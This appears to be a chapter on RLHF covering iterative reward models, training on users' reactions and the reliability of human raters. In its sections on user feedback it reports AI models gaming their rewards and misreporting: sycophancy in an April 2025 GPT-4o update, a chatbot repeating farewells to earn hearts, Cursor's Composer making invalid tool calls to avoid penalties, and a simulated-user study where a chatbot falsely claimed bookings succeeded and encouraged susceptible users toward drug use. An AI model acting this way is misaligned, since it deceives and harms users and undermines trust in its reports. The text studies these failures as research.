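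Variety depends partly on what evaluators are asked to do. For data on harmful requests, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to provoke the model and choose the more harmful response. Conversations therefore became more harmful as they went on, and the reward model had few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Some early policies instead learned a stock answer, recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers partly fixed this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and planned to ask crowdworkers to choose the best response in future.

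Periodic and online collection also create a feedback loop, because the policy generates the outputs used to train its next reward model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) treats this loop as a game between the policy and the reward model, and proposes a penalty based on how sensitive the reward model's parameters are to retraining on the policy's outputs.

Developers need to hold back some judgements to detect overoptimisation. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and used the other only to check it. The two models gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model. This check needs no new judgements,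 but each reward model gets only half the data. The check also misses errors that the two models share, which are likely because both learned from the same kind of output.

The more reliable check is to ask people to compare the current policy with an earlier one. If the current policy's true win rate is 55%, its expected lead over 50% equals two standard errors after about 400 comparisons. Halving that lead quadruples the number of comparisons needed. Developers can later train on these judgements, but they then need new ones for the next check.

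There are two decisions about when to stop: when to end a round and when to end the whole process. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a policy should move for a given number of comparisons. They proved, in a simplified model, that the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons raises log M by only 0.69, so it justifies only a slightly larger K.

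Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a simulated evaluator and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In the main experiment, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain and log M explained 99.0%, so the results show steeply diminishing returns but hardly distinguish between the two formulas. The researchers selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed policy and didn't train a new one. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence for the same gain, so a developer can't simply use log M as the limit for a training run. The theory also assumes that developers choose which pairs to compare without using earlier verdicts, so it describes offline collection and doesn't establish how much better several rounds could do.

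The plateau that Wolf and colleagues found suggests ending the whole process when another round costs more than its improvement is worth. But three rounds may be too few in other settings. In a five-round experiment with an AI judge, *Alignment Tampering* (2026) found that a bias in the policy's outputs grew quickly for three rounds and was substantially suppressed only in the fifth, with some loss of quality.

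### Refreshed reward models and retrained discriminators

Like a GAN discriminator, a refreshed reward model changes as the policy changes. The discriminator can change in every training cycle, but the reward model can change only after people make new comparisons.

Retraining a discriminator changes the policy's training target, because the new discriminator lowers the score of anything the policy overproduces, even if evaluators prefer it. Updating a reward model corrects its estimate of what evaluators want, and the target stays the same unless the evaluators change their minds.

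A discriminator has an advantage over a reward model when the policy develops a bad habit. If people write 20-word summaries and the policy drifts to 100 words, the discriminator can detect the difference immediately, while a reward model may keep rewarding length until evaluators compare some of the long summaries. But the discriminator would react the same way to an improvement that human writers seldom make, because it receives no new information about what people prefer.

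Wang and colleagues tried to keep a reward model up to date without new judgements. Their method, MetaRM, first takes a trial step that spreads out the reward model's scores for the policy's latest outputs. It then measures how well the adjusted model predicts the old human comparisons, and uses the gradient of that measure to update the original model. This favours changes that fit the old comparisons and also help the model tell the new outputs apart. The researchers report consistent improvement over three to four rounds on two datasets. However, spreading out the scores doesn't guarantee that they rank the outputs correctly, and only new judgements can show which of the new outputs people prefer.

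## Using the reactions of a product's users

Once a model is in a product, its users continually react to its latest outputs without being asked. Some press a thumbs-up button, some complain, and some give up and leave. A developer can collect these reactions within hours of releasing a new version, whereas Anthropic's rounds with crowdworkers took about a week each.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

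Users give explicit feedback when they rate an output, for example with a thumbs up or down, a heart emoji, or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback comes from other behaviour, such as accepting a suggested line of code, editing it, abandoning a conversation or returning the next day.

The developer has to decide how each behaviour counts. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to training a code-completion model on live use, counts a suggestion as accepted if the programmer presses Tab. It counts the suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A good suggestion can therefore be counted as rejected because the programmer stopped to answer the phone.

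Follow-up messages contain more detail. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o classify users' messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of the messages repeated a request with some feedback or clarification, and only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. The researchers had a model rewrite its answer to address each complaint, then used DPO to favour the rewrite over the original. However, they had replaced ChatGPT's answers with those of a Llama model, so the rewritten answers were not the ones users had complained about. In a separate test on mathematics, simulated users pointed out faulty steps without correcting them. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

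Users also leave a lot unsaid. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people to note their private reactions while chatting with an AI model. One traveller thought that a checklist was generic and that it ignored the conference they were going to, but their next message only asked for a more structured breakdown. Leading language models had difficulty inferring such thoughts from the conversation.

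### How users differ from paid raters

A paid rater usually judges answers to other people's questions and follows the developer's guidelines. A user asks their own question, knows what the answer is for, and may know the subject better than any rater. But nobody trains or pays users to judge carefully. A developer can test paid raters with questions whose answers it already knows, or show them the same pair of answers twice, but neither check works well on users, who bring their own questions. Users also have their own aims, such as getting a task done, having some company, or getting confirmation that they are right.

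Few users react, and those who do aren't a random sample. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's AI chatbot receive a heart. Hearts are most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and users often give one as they end the conversation.

Uneven response rates can reverse a ranking. Suppose 1,000 users see answer A and 1,000 see answer B. A satisfies 700 of them and B satisfies 500, but B ends with a warm farewell. If 1% of A's satisfied users and 2% of B's give a heart, A gets 7 hearts and B gets 10. With a million users each, the totals would be 7,000 and 10,000, so a larger sample would make the ranking look more certain without correcting it.

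### Finding the users who answer carefully

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, proposed a way to identify careless users when a chatbot shows two answers and asks which is better. The two answers usually come from the same model. Cai and Li instead take one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, so that careful users should choose the stronger model's answer more often. They assume that

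P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

where μ is how often a fully careful user would pick the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. If μ is 0.74, a user with η at 1 picks the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a user with η at 0.2 does so in about 27.

An expectation-maximisation algorithm estimates η. It starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies among users, uses each user's choices to estimate their η, revises the guess to fit those estimates, and repeats. Choices alone don't determine η, since a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 0.6 or mostly guessing with μ at 1. Cai and Li therefore suggest that experts first label a few dozen comparisons to estimate μ.

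In a test of the method, 400 simulated users made 50 choices each, with a reward model supplying the careful answers. With μ at 0.74, DPO on all the choices produced a model that beat the original 60% of the time. Keeping only the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised this to 64%, and filtering by their true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%. When both answers came from the same model, filtering made no difference.

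The experiments don't show whether real users fit the formula. The simplest version also assumes that μ is the same for everyone. A user who carefully chooses the shorter answer might pick each model half the time and look careless, so filtering could remove minority tastes along with random clicks. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users to reduce this problem.

### When a user likes a wrong answer

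Suppose a tenant whose flatmate owes rent asks a chatbot who has to pay. Their lease makes each tenant liable for the whole rent, but the chatbot says the tenant owes only half. The tenant is relieved and presses thumbs up. Two months later, the landlord demands the flatmate's share, but the training data still contains the thumbs up for the wrong answer.

The tenant wasn't careless. Their thumbs up accurately records that the answer pleased them, but it isn't evidence that the answer was correct. Collecting more reactions would average out random clicks, but other tenants in the same position would probably like the answer too. Filtering for attentive users wouldn't help either, because a careful reader can still be wrong about the law. A paid rater with the lease to hand and no money at stake would be more likely to notice the error.

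User approval is better evidence of correctness when users find out quickly whether an answer works. A programmer may discover a bad suggestion within minutes, when the code fails to run.

A model trained on approval can become sycophantic, meaning that it tends to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. For example, it may agree with their opinions or praise their plans. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

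### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, when the product had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two explanations.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave more detail. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change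 had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An added reward can make training favour flattery if its weight is large enough. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 1 point higher. If the thumbs reward has a weight of w and the primary reward has a weight of 1 − w, the flattering answer gets the higher total score when w exceeds one third. OpenAI's statements don't include the real weights or a test of the update without the thumbs reward, so it is unclear how much that reward contributed.

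Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the developer compares their behaviour with that of other users. Those who tried the update seemed to like it. However, the A/B test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a flattering answer could do well on it, just as it could on the new reward.

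Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. The company chose to rely on the positive numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

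OpenAI said it would block future releases over issues such as deception, unreliability or problems with personality, even if the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement, OpenAI also said it was revising how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

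### Training on hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues measured the effects of giving user approval more weight in training. They trained a reward model called P[Love] to predict whether a user would give an answer a heart. Its million training examples included 100,000 answers with hearts, about as many as 100 million messages would normally produce. They then trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with rewards for helpfulness and safety, both based on annotators' judgements. The weight on P[Love] differed between versions. In an A/B test, each version answered about a million prompts from real users.

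| Weight on P[Love] | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to about 280 more hearts per million answers. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The version with the largest gain scored 16% lower on helpfulness, although Han and colleagues write that helpfulness and safety were maintained.

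In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The version with the highest weight sometimes exploited this, saying goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on P[Love] also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

P[Love]'s average score predicted the change in the rate of hearts well, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier models. But P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so the researchers considered it useful mainly for tone and style.

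Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, encountered similar problems with Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave no thumbs up to a clarifying question but did react to the final answer, so a model fitted to their reactions favoured long answers over questions. Some activities also attracted more positive reactions than others, so the model could predict reactions well by recognising the activity instead of judging the answer. The team decided not to use such models as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, and used predictions of a thumbs up, and of whether the user would continue the conversation, only to help select examples for supervised training.

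### New versions every few hours at Cursor

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses a policy gradient to train its Tab model on programmers' reactions. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is

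0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

Cursor's Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so it can learn from users' reactions directly, without a reward model to imitate them. Policy gradients need reactions to the current version, and Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

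In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours, after running automated tests for regressions. In an A/B test, Composer's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

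Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had discarded examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as the one for reading files. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less often and changed the reward.

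Cursor and Meta both trained models with rewards that did not measure whether a clarifying question was worth asking. Cursor's model came to ask too many because asking a question avoided the penalty for a bad edit. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, clarifying questions became too rare because they were less likely than a friendly farewell to earn a heart.

Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are harder to get away with in live use, because real users object when a model doesn't do what they need. This is plausible for code, which users can run, but less reassuring in the tenant's case, because the tenant had no complaint until the landlord's demand arrived.

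### Models that target susceptible users

Some users are easier to please with harmful answers than others, and a model can learn to identify them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot's tool for booking tickets failed. Users couldn't see the tool and disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded.

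In another setting, users told the chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Only 2% of them gave positive feedback when it encouraged them to give in, and the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot also received background information about each user. After training, it encouraged the susceptible users and gave sound advice to almost everyone else.

Tailoring advice to the user earns more reward than giving everyone sound advice. In a simplified example, sound advice for everyone pleases 98% of users, while tailored advice pleases all of them. A developer who looked only at average approval would see it rise by 2 percentage points.

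Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues tried mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the training set, but this did little to reduce the harm. They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead began to talk users out of the trip.

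All the evidence comes from simulated users, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected problems. They concede that one setting, in which users had good experiences after taking harmful advice, is unrealistic. The experiments show that training can produce targeted manipulation if some users reward it, but they don't measure how often real users do. Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about them, although training can also produce models that mislead raters in general.

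### The case for and against user feedback

One advantage of user feedback is its scale. In 14 seconds, Tab receives about as many requests as the total number of comparisons Stiennon and colleagues collected for their summarisation project, though not every request leads to a suggestion. Another advantage is that the feedback comes from real situations, so developers don't have to simulate users. Jackson and colleagues point out that simulating a programmer is much harder than simulating the programmer's computer.

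Live use also provides up-to-date training data. Nie and colleagues trained the same model on two sets of prompts, one from conversations with its latest version and the other from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on the newer prompts got 10.6% more engagement among active users. Reward models also became outdated quickly. On conversations from the next batch of data, they predicted annotators' choices with 56% to 62% accuracy, compared with at least 72% after training on that batch.

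Users' feedback reflects what they think at the time, and the few who respond may differ from the rest. A model can also change the judgements it later trains on. Interconnects' *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream* called this second-order feedback and compared it to advertising, which can affect what people buy weeks later. A user who hears constant praise from a chatbot may come to expect it and rate a frank answer lower. A week-long A/B test could miss such a change, and even long-term satisfaction could rise as users' standards shift.

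Developers can get realistic, fresh data from users without using their verdicts as rewards. Nie and colleagues took conversations from live use and filtered them for privacy and safety, but relied mainly on trained annotators to judge the answers. They then ran A/B tests to check the effect on users. Seven of the eight versions they released after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4% among active users. With the other, version 12, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%, even though a reward model fitted to user conversations gave it a 70.7% win rate over its predecessor. The team afterwards treated a win rate above 65% as a warning of overoptimisation. The A/B tests measure how much people use the product's characters, so they can't show whether the conversations were good for them.

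## How reliable human judgements are

Trained annotators avoid some of the problems with users' reactions, but they also disagree with one another and change their minds. Suppose a rater compares the two summaries of the flatmate post and picks B, the vague one, although most people pick A. There are several possible explanations:

- The choice was a random slip. The rater meant to pick A and pressed the wrong key.
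- The rater has a systematic bias, such as a habit of favouring the shorter summary. They would make the same choice again, and other raters may share the habit.
- The rater has different values and thinks that a summary shouldn't mention a private debt.
- The rater has no opinion, but the form requires an answer.

A recorded choice looks the same whether it reflects a random slip, a shared bias, a difference in values or no opinion at all. Developers need further measurements to tell these cases apart, and each calls for a different response. Collecting more judgements cancels out random slips but not a shared bias. Developers can learn nothing from the answer of someone with no opinion. A difference in values isn't an error, so developers have to decide whose values the model should follow.

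### Agreement, consistency and validity

Agreement is how often different raters give the same answer. Consistency is how often one rater gives the same answer when asked again. Validity is whether the answers measure what the developer wants to know.

Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. Suppose a post says that a flatmate owes two months' rent. A fluent summary says three months, and a clumsy one says two. Five raters who haven't read the post all prefer the fluent summary, and do so again a week later. Their agreement and consistency are perfect, but their judgements are useless as a measure of accuracy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists preferences for fluent wrong answers and for longer answers among the common errors in preference data.

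Large samples don't remove a bias that most raters share. *LLMAdBench* (2026) measured people's preferences for how chatbots place advertisements in answers. It repeatedly split the judgements into random halves and estimated the preferences from each half. The split-half reliability was 0.966 for unlabelled advertisements and 0.975 for labelled ones, where 1 would be perfect. The pooled preferences are therefore very stable, but a shared bias would appear in both halves.

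Validity is hard to measure because there is seldom an independent correct answer. Simulated tasks with a known reward are an exception. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), human preferences about a simulated robot hand contradicted the true reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another. Random choices would contradict it about 50% of the time, so random errors alone are unlikely to explain the 60%. People may have judged something else, such as how smoothly the hand moved.

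People are also inconsistent about their own preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared chatbot answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Ten returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. This rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few repeats the difference could be due to chance.

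### Correcting agreement for chance

Two raters who answer at random will sometimes agree. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two raters each accept or reject the same 100 summaries:

| | Rater 2 accepts | Rater 2 rejects | Total |
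|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 accepts | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Rater 1 rejects | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The raters agree on 70 of the 100 summaries. If their decisions were unrelated, both would accept 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the summaries and both would reject 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so they would agree on 50% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on almost everything. In a check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots use remembered preferences, one person accepted all 200 items and another accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. When nearly all the items deserve the same label, kappa is a poor measure of the raters' reliability, and the raw agreement is worth reporting too.

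The form of the question affects how much evaluators agree. In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), five people judged AI-generated videos. Raw agreement was 77% (kappa 0.49) when they passed or failed single videos and 55% (kappa 0.35) when they compared two. These figures imply chance agreement of about 55% for pass/fail and 30% for comparisons. Chance therefore explains part of the difference in raw agreement, but kappa, which corrects for chance, is still higher for pass/fail.

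This result seems to contradict Christiano and colleagues, who found comparisons more consistent than scores. But answering a pass/fail question about a specific fault, such as a deformed body, is easier than rating a video on a general scale. Comparisons are hard when both videos are about equally good, and Lian and colleagues attribute much of the noise in comparisons to such pairs.

Kappa can also measure one rater's consistency, by comparing their first and second answers. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) did this for two experts who judged descriptions of video for people who can't see it. The experts were more consistent about overall quality (kappa 0.72 and 0.80) than about whether a description handled a character badly (0.29) or left a gap in the context (0.04). Kappa tends to be low for rare faults, so the last two figures may understate their consistency.

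### The cost of random errors

Suppose a share p of careful raters would prefer A, and each recorded answer flips with probability ε. The recorded share is then

(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p) = 0.5 + (1 − 2ε) × (p − 0.5)

A's lead over 50% shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε. If 70% of careful raters prefer A and 25% of answers flip, the recorded share is 60%, so the lead falls from 20 points to 10. As when comparing two versions of a policy, halving the lead quadruples the number of labels needed. In general, the number grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)²:

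| Answers that flip (ε) | Remaining signal (1 − 2ε) | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 35% | 0.3 | 11 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

Asking raters the same question twice gives an estimate of ε. If flips are independent, a rater gives the same answer both times with probability a = (1 − ε)² + ε², so 2a − 1 = (1 − 2ε)². In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a is 68%, so (1 − 2ε)² is 0.36, which corresponds to an ε of 20% and 2.8 times as many labels. This is only a rough estimate, because some participants may have switched to "about the same" instead of the other answer.

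Uniform random flips don't change which answer a reward model prefers on average, but they make the gaps between rewards too small. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction called robust DPO, which uses the loss

((1 − ε) × loss for the recorded choice − ε × loss for the opposite choice)/(1 − 2ε)

On average, this equals the loss that error-free labels would give. The developer must know ε, which the guide puts between 5% and 20% for most real data. The correction removes the bias, but it can't restore the lost information, because dividing by 1 − 2ε also magnifies the remaining random error.

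Another remedy is to take a majority vote. If three raters are each right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right with probability

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

The vote takes three judgements but, by the formula above, is worth only about 1.9 single judgements, so for training it is often better to have people judge three different pairs once each. Majority votes make more sense for a test set, where developers want each verdict to be right.

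### Errors that raters share

Adding more raters can make the majority's judgement less accurate when raters tend to make the same mistake. If each rater has a 40% chance of choosing a clumsy but accurate summary over a fluent but false one, the majority of three raters is right 35% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 2% of the time.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that sustained strain, for example from reading distressing material, could give raters a shared bias towards answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If strain affects a fraction f of judgements and changes the probability of preferring such an answer by δ, the recorded share of judgements favouring it changes by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, a 50% preference is recorded as 53%, and collecting more labels from the same raters would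 not correct the error.

Training can amplify a shift of this size. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rise in the preference rate from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the reward gap. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of giving the comforting answer rise by a factor of exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3.

Shared conditions also make raters' answers correlated, so a large workforce provides less independent evidence than its size suggests. If N raters work in groups of n and the correlation within a group is ρ, they are equivalent to

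N/(1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent raters. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about 48.

These values are illustrative. The hypothesis that strain changes preference judgements is plausible but untested, and the paper has no direct evidence for it. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose testing whether raters' preference for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing content, but this would require companies' private records of individual raters.

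Better evidence that labelling can change over time comes from a different task. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students also gave longer and longer runs of the same label, which may mean they had stopped thinking about each tweet. The students worked faster as the project went on, but they sped up well before agreement fell most sharply.

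The three students agreed more when they labelled a tweet at about the same time. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets they all labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. Later batches were more spread out and coincided with university deadlines, so the study can't separate fatigue from scheduling. The near-perfect agreement within a minute is also a little suspicious. The labelling tool hid the students' answers from each other, but if they sat together and talked, they would agree more without labelling any better.

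A rater's standards can also change from one session to the next. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, two annotators each labelled 80 hidden repeats and kept their original label on 61 and 67 of them. One annotator called 5.6% of the recent examples annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The items were in random order, so this drift affected every group of papers about equally and had little effect on comparisons between them. For the same reason, a developer comparing two versions of a model should mix their outputs in the same session.

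### Estimates of noise in public datasets

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the label noise in five preference datasets. Their estimate was the share of labels flagged by Cleanlab, a program that detects labels that conflict with a model's predictions.

| Dataset | Who judged | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
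| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

A flag means that a label is surprising, and nobody checked whether the flagged labels were wrong. Pan and colleagues also analysed each answer separately, whereas the labels in HH-RLHF and SHP come from people choosing between answers. A poor answer that beat a worse one has a positive label, which looks like an error without the other answer for comparison.

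Anthropic's results suggest that the 39% estimate for HH-RLHF is too high. The dataset includes the helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic's weekly rounds, and Anthropic's reward model predicted 67% to 74% of the choices in that data. If 39% of the choices had been flipped at random, even a perfect reward model would have matched only 61%. The high estimates probably reflect both real errors and the difficulty of predicting a comparison from one answer. This matters because the training method that Pan and colleagues propose uses the estimate to decide how much data to ignore.

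Errors probably aren't spread evenly either. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) tested training methods on data in which pairs of answers with similar reward scores were more likely to be mislabelled. These errors do less harm than errors spread evenly across all pairs, because confusing two almost equally good answers matters little. The researchers added the errors themselves, so the experiment doesn't show where real raters make mistakes.

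### Answers without a stable preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers have refined ways to combine human judgements without first checking that the judgements are preferences at all. They distinguish four types of response:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion, and it contains no information about their values.
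- A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. It contains some information, but a different wording might produce a different answer.
- A measurement artefact is an answer that results from the procedure, for example because the rater misunderstood the task.
- A genuine preference is a view that the person really holds, even if it isn't fully settled.

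Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these types in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers in conversation. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was on a scale from 0 to 100.

In the PRISM test, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where the same person had scored an identical answer to an identical prompt more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave the same routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

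The sample contained only inconsistent cases, so it doesn't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. The classification also depended on the researchers' view of which topics people could have preferences about. For example, a score for a greeting might reflect the rest of the conversation.

PluriHarms compared each person's scores for prompts that made the same request in different words. On three such pairs, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The averages help separate random variation from a shared effect of wording. On a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters gave very different scores, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so the individual differences cancelled out. On a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. More raters wouldn't remove this gap, which is a bias unless the raters saw a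 real difference between the two requests.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined how inconsistent raters affect pooled verdicts. They measured each rater's inconsistency by dividing the variation in that person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variation in random sets of prompts the same person had rated. According to the paper's summary, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points.

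The effects are smaller in the detailed results. The 13 points are the difference between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. The researchers compared verdicts by simulating panels of five raters. The majority verdict differed from that of panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when panels had only the more consistent raters, and on 11 prompts when they had only the less consistent ones. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since small panels drawn from the same people can reach different verdicts.

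Another weakness of the inconsistency measure is that it can treat careful distinctions as inconsistency. The prompts in PluriHarms deliberately range from harmless to dangerous. A rater who gives a low score to a harmless question about self-harm and a high score to a dangerous one has varied ratings within that theme and can therefore look inconsistent, while someone who rates every mention of self-harm as very harmful counts as consistent. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters gave higher harm ratings.

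### Can a model learn from inconsistent answers?

An inconsistent rater may still have a weak preference. Someone who picks A over B 75% of the time prefers A to some degree, and the Bradley–Terry formula represents this as a reward gap of log 3, or about 1.1. Enough of these answers would let a reward model learn the gap, so discarding them would waste information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument for many constructed preferences, but object that it doesn't distinguish these preferences from non-attitudes or from answers that depend on wording and order.

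Non-attitudes, the answers of people who have no opinion, do little harm if those people choose at random. Their answers split evenly, so they shrink the reward gap towards zero without favouring either side. If 30% of all answers are random, half of those are wrong, so the error rate ε is 15% and the developer needs about twice as many labels as it would without them.

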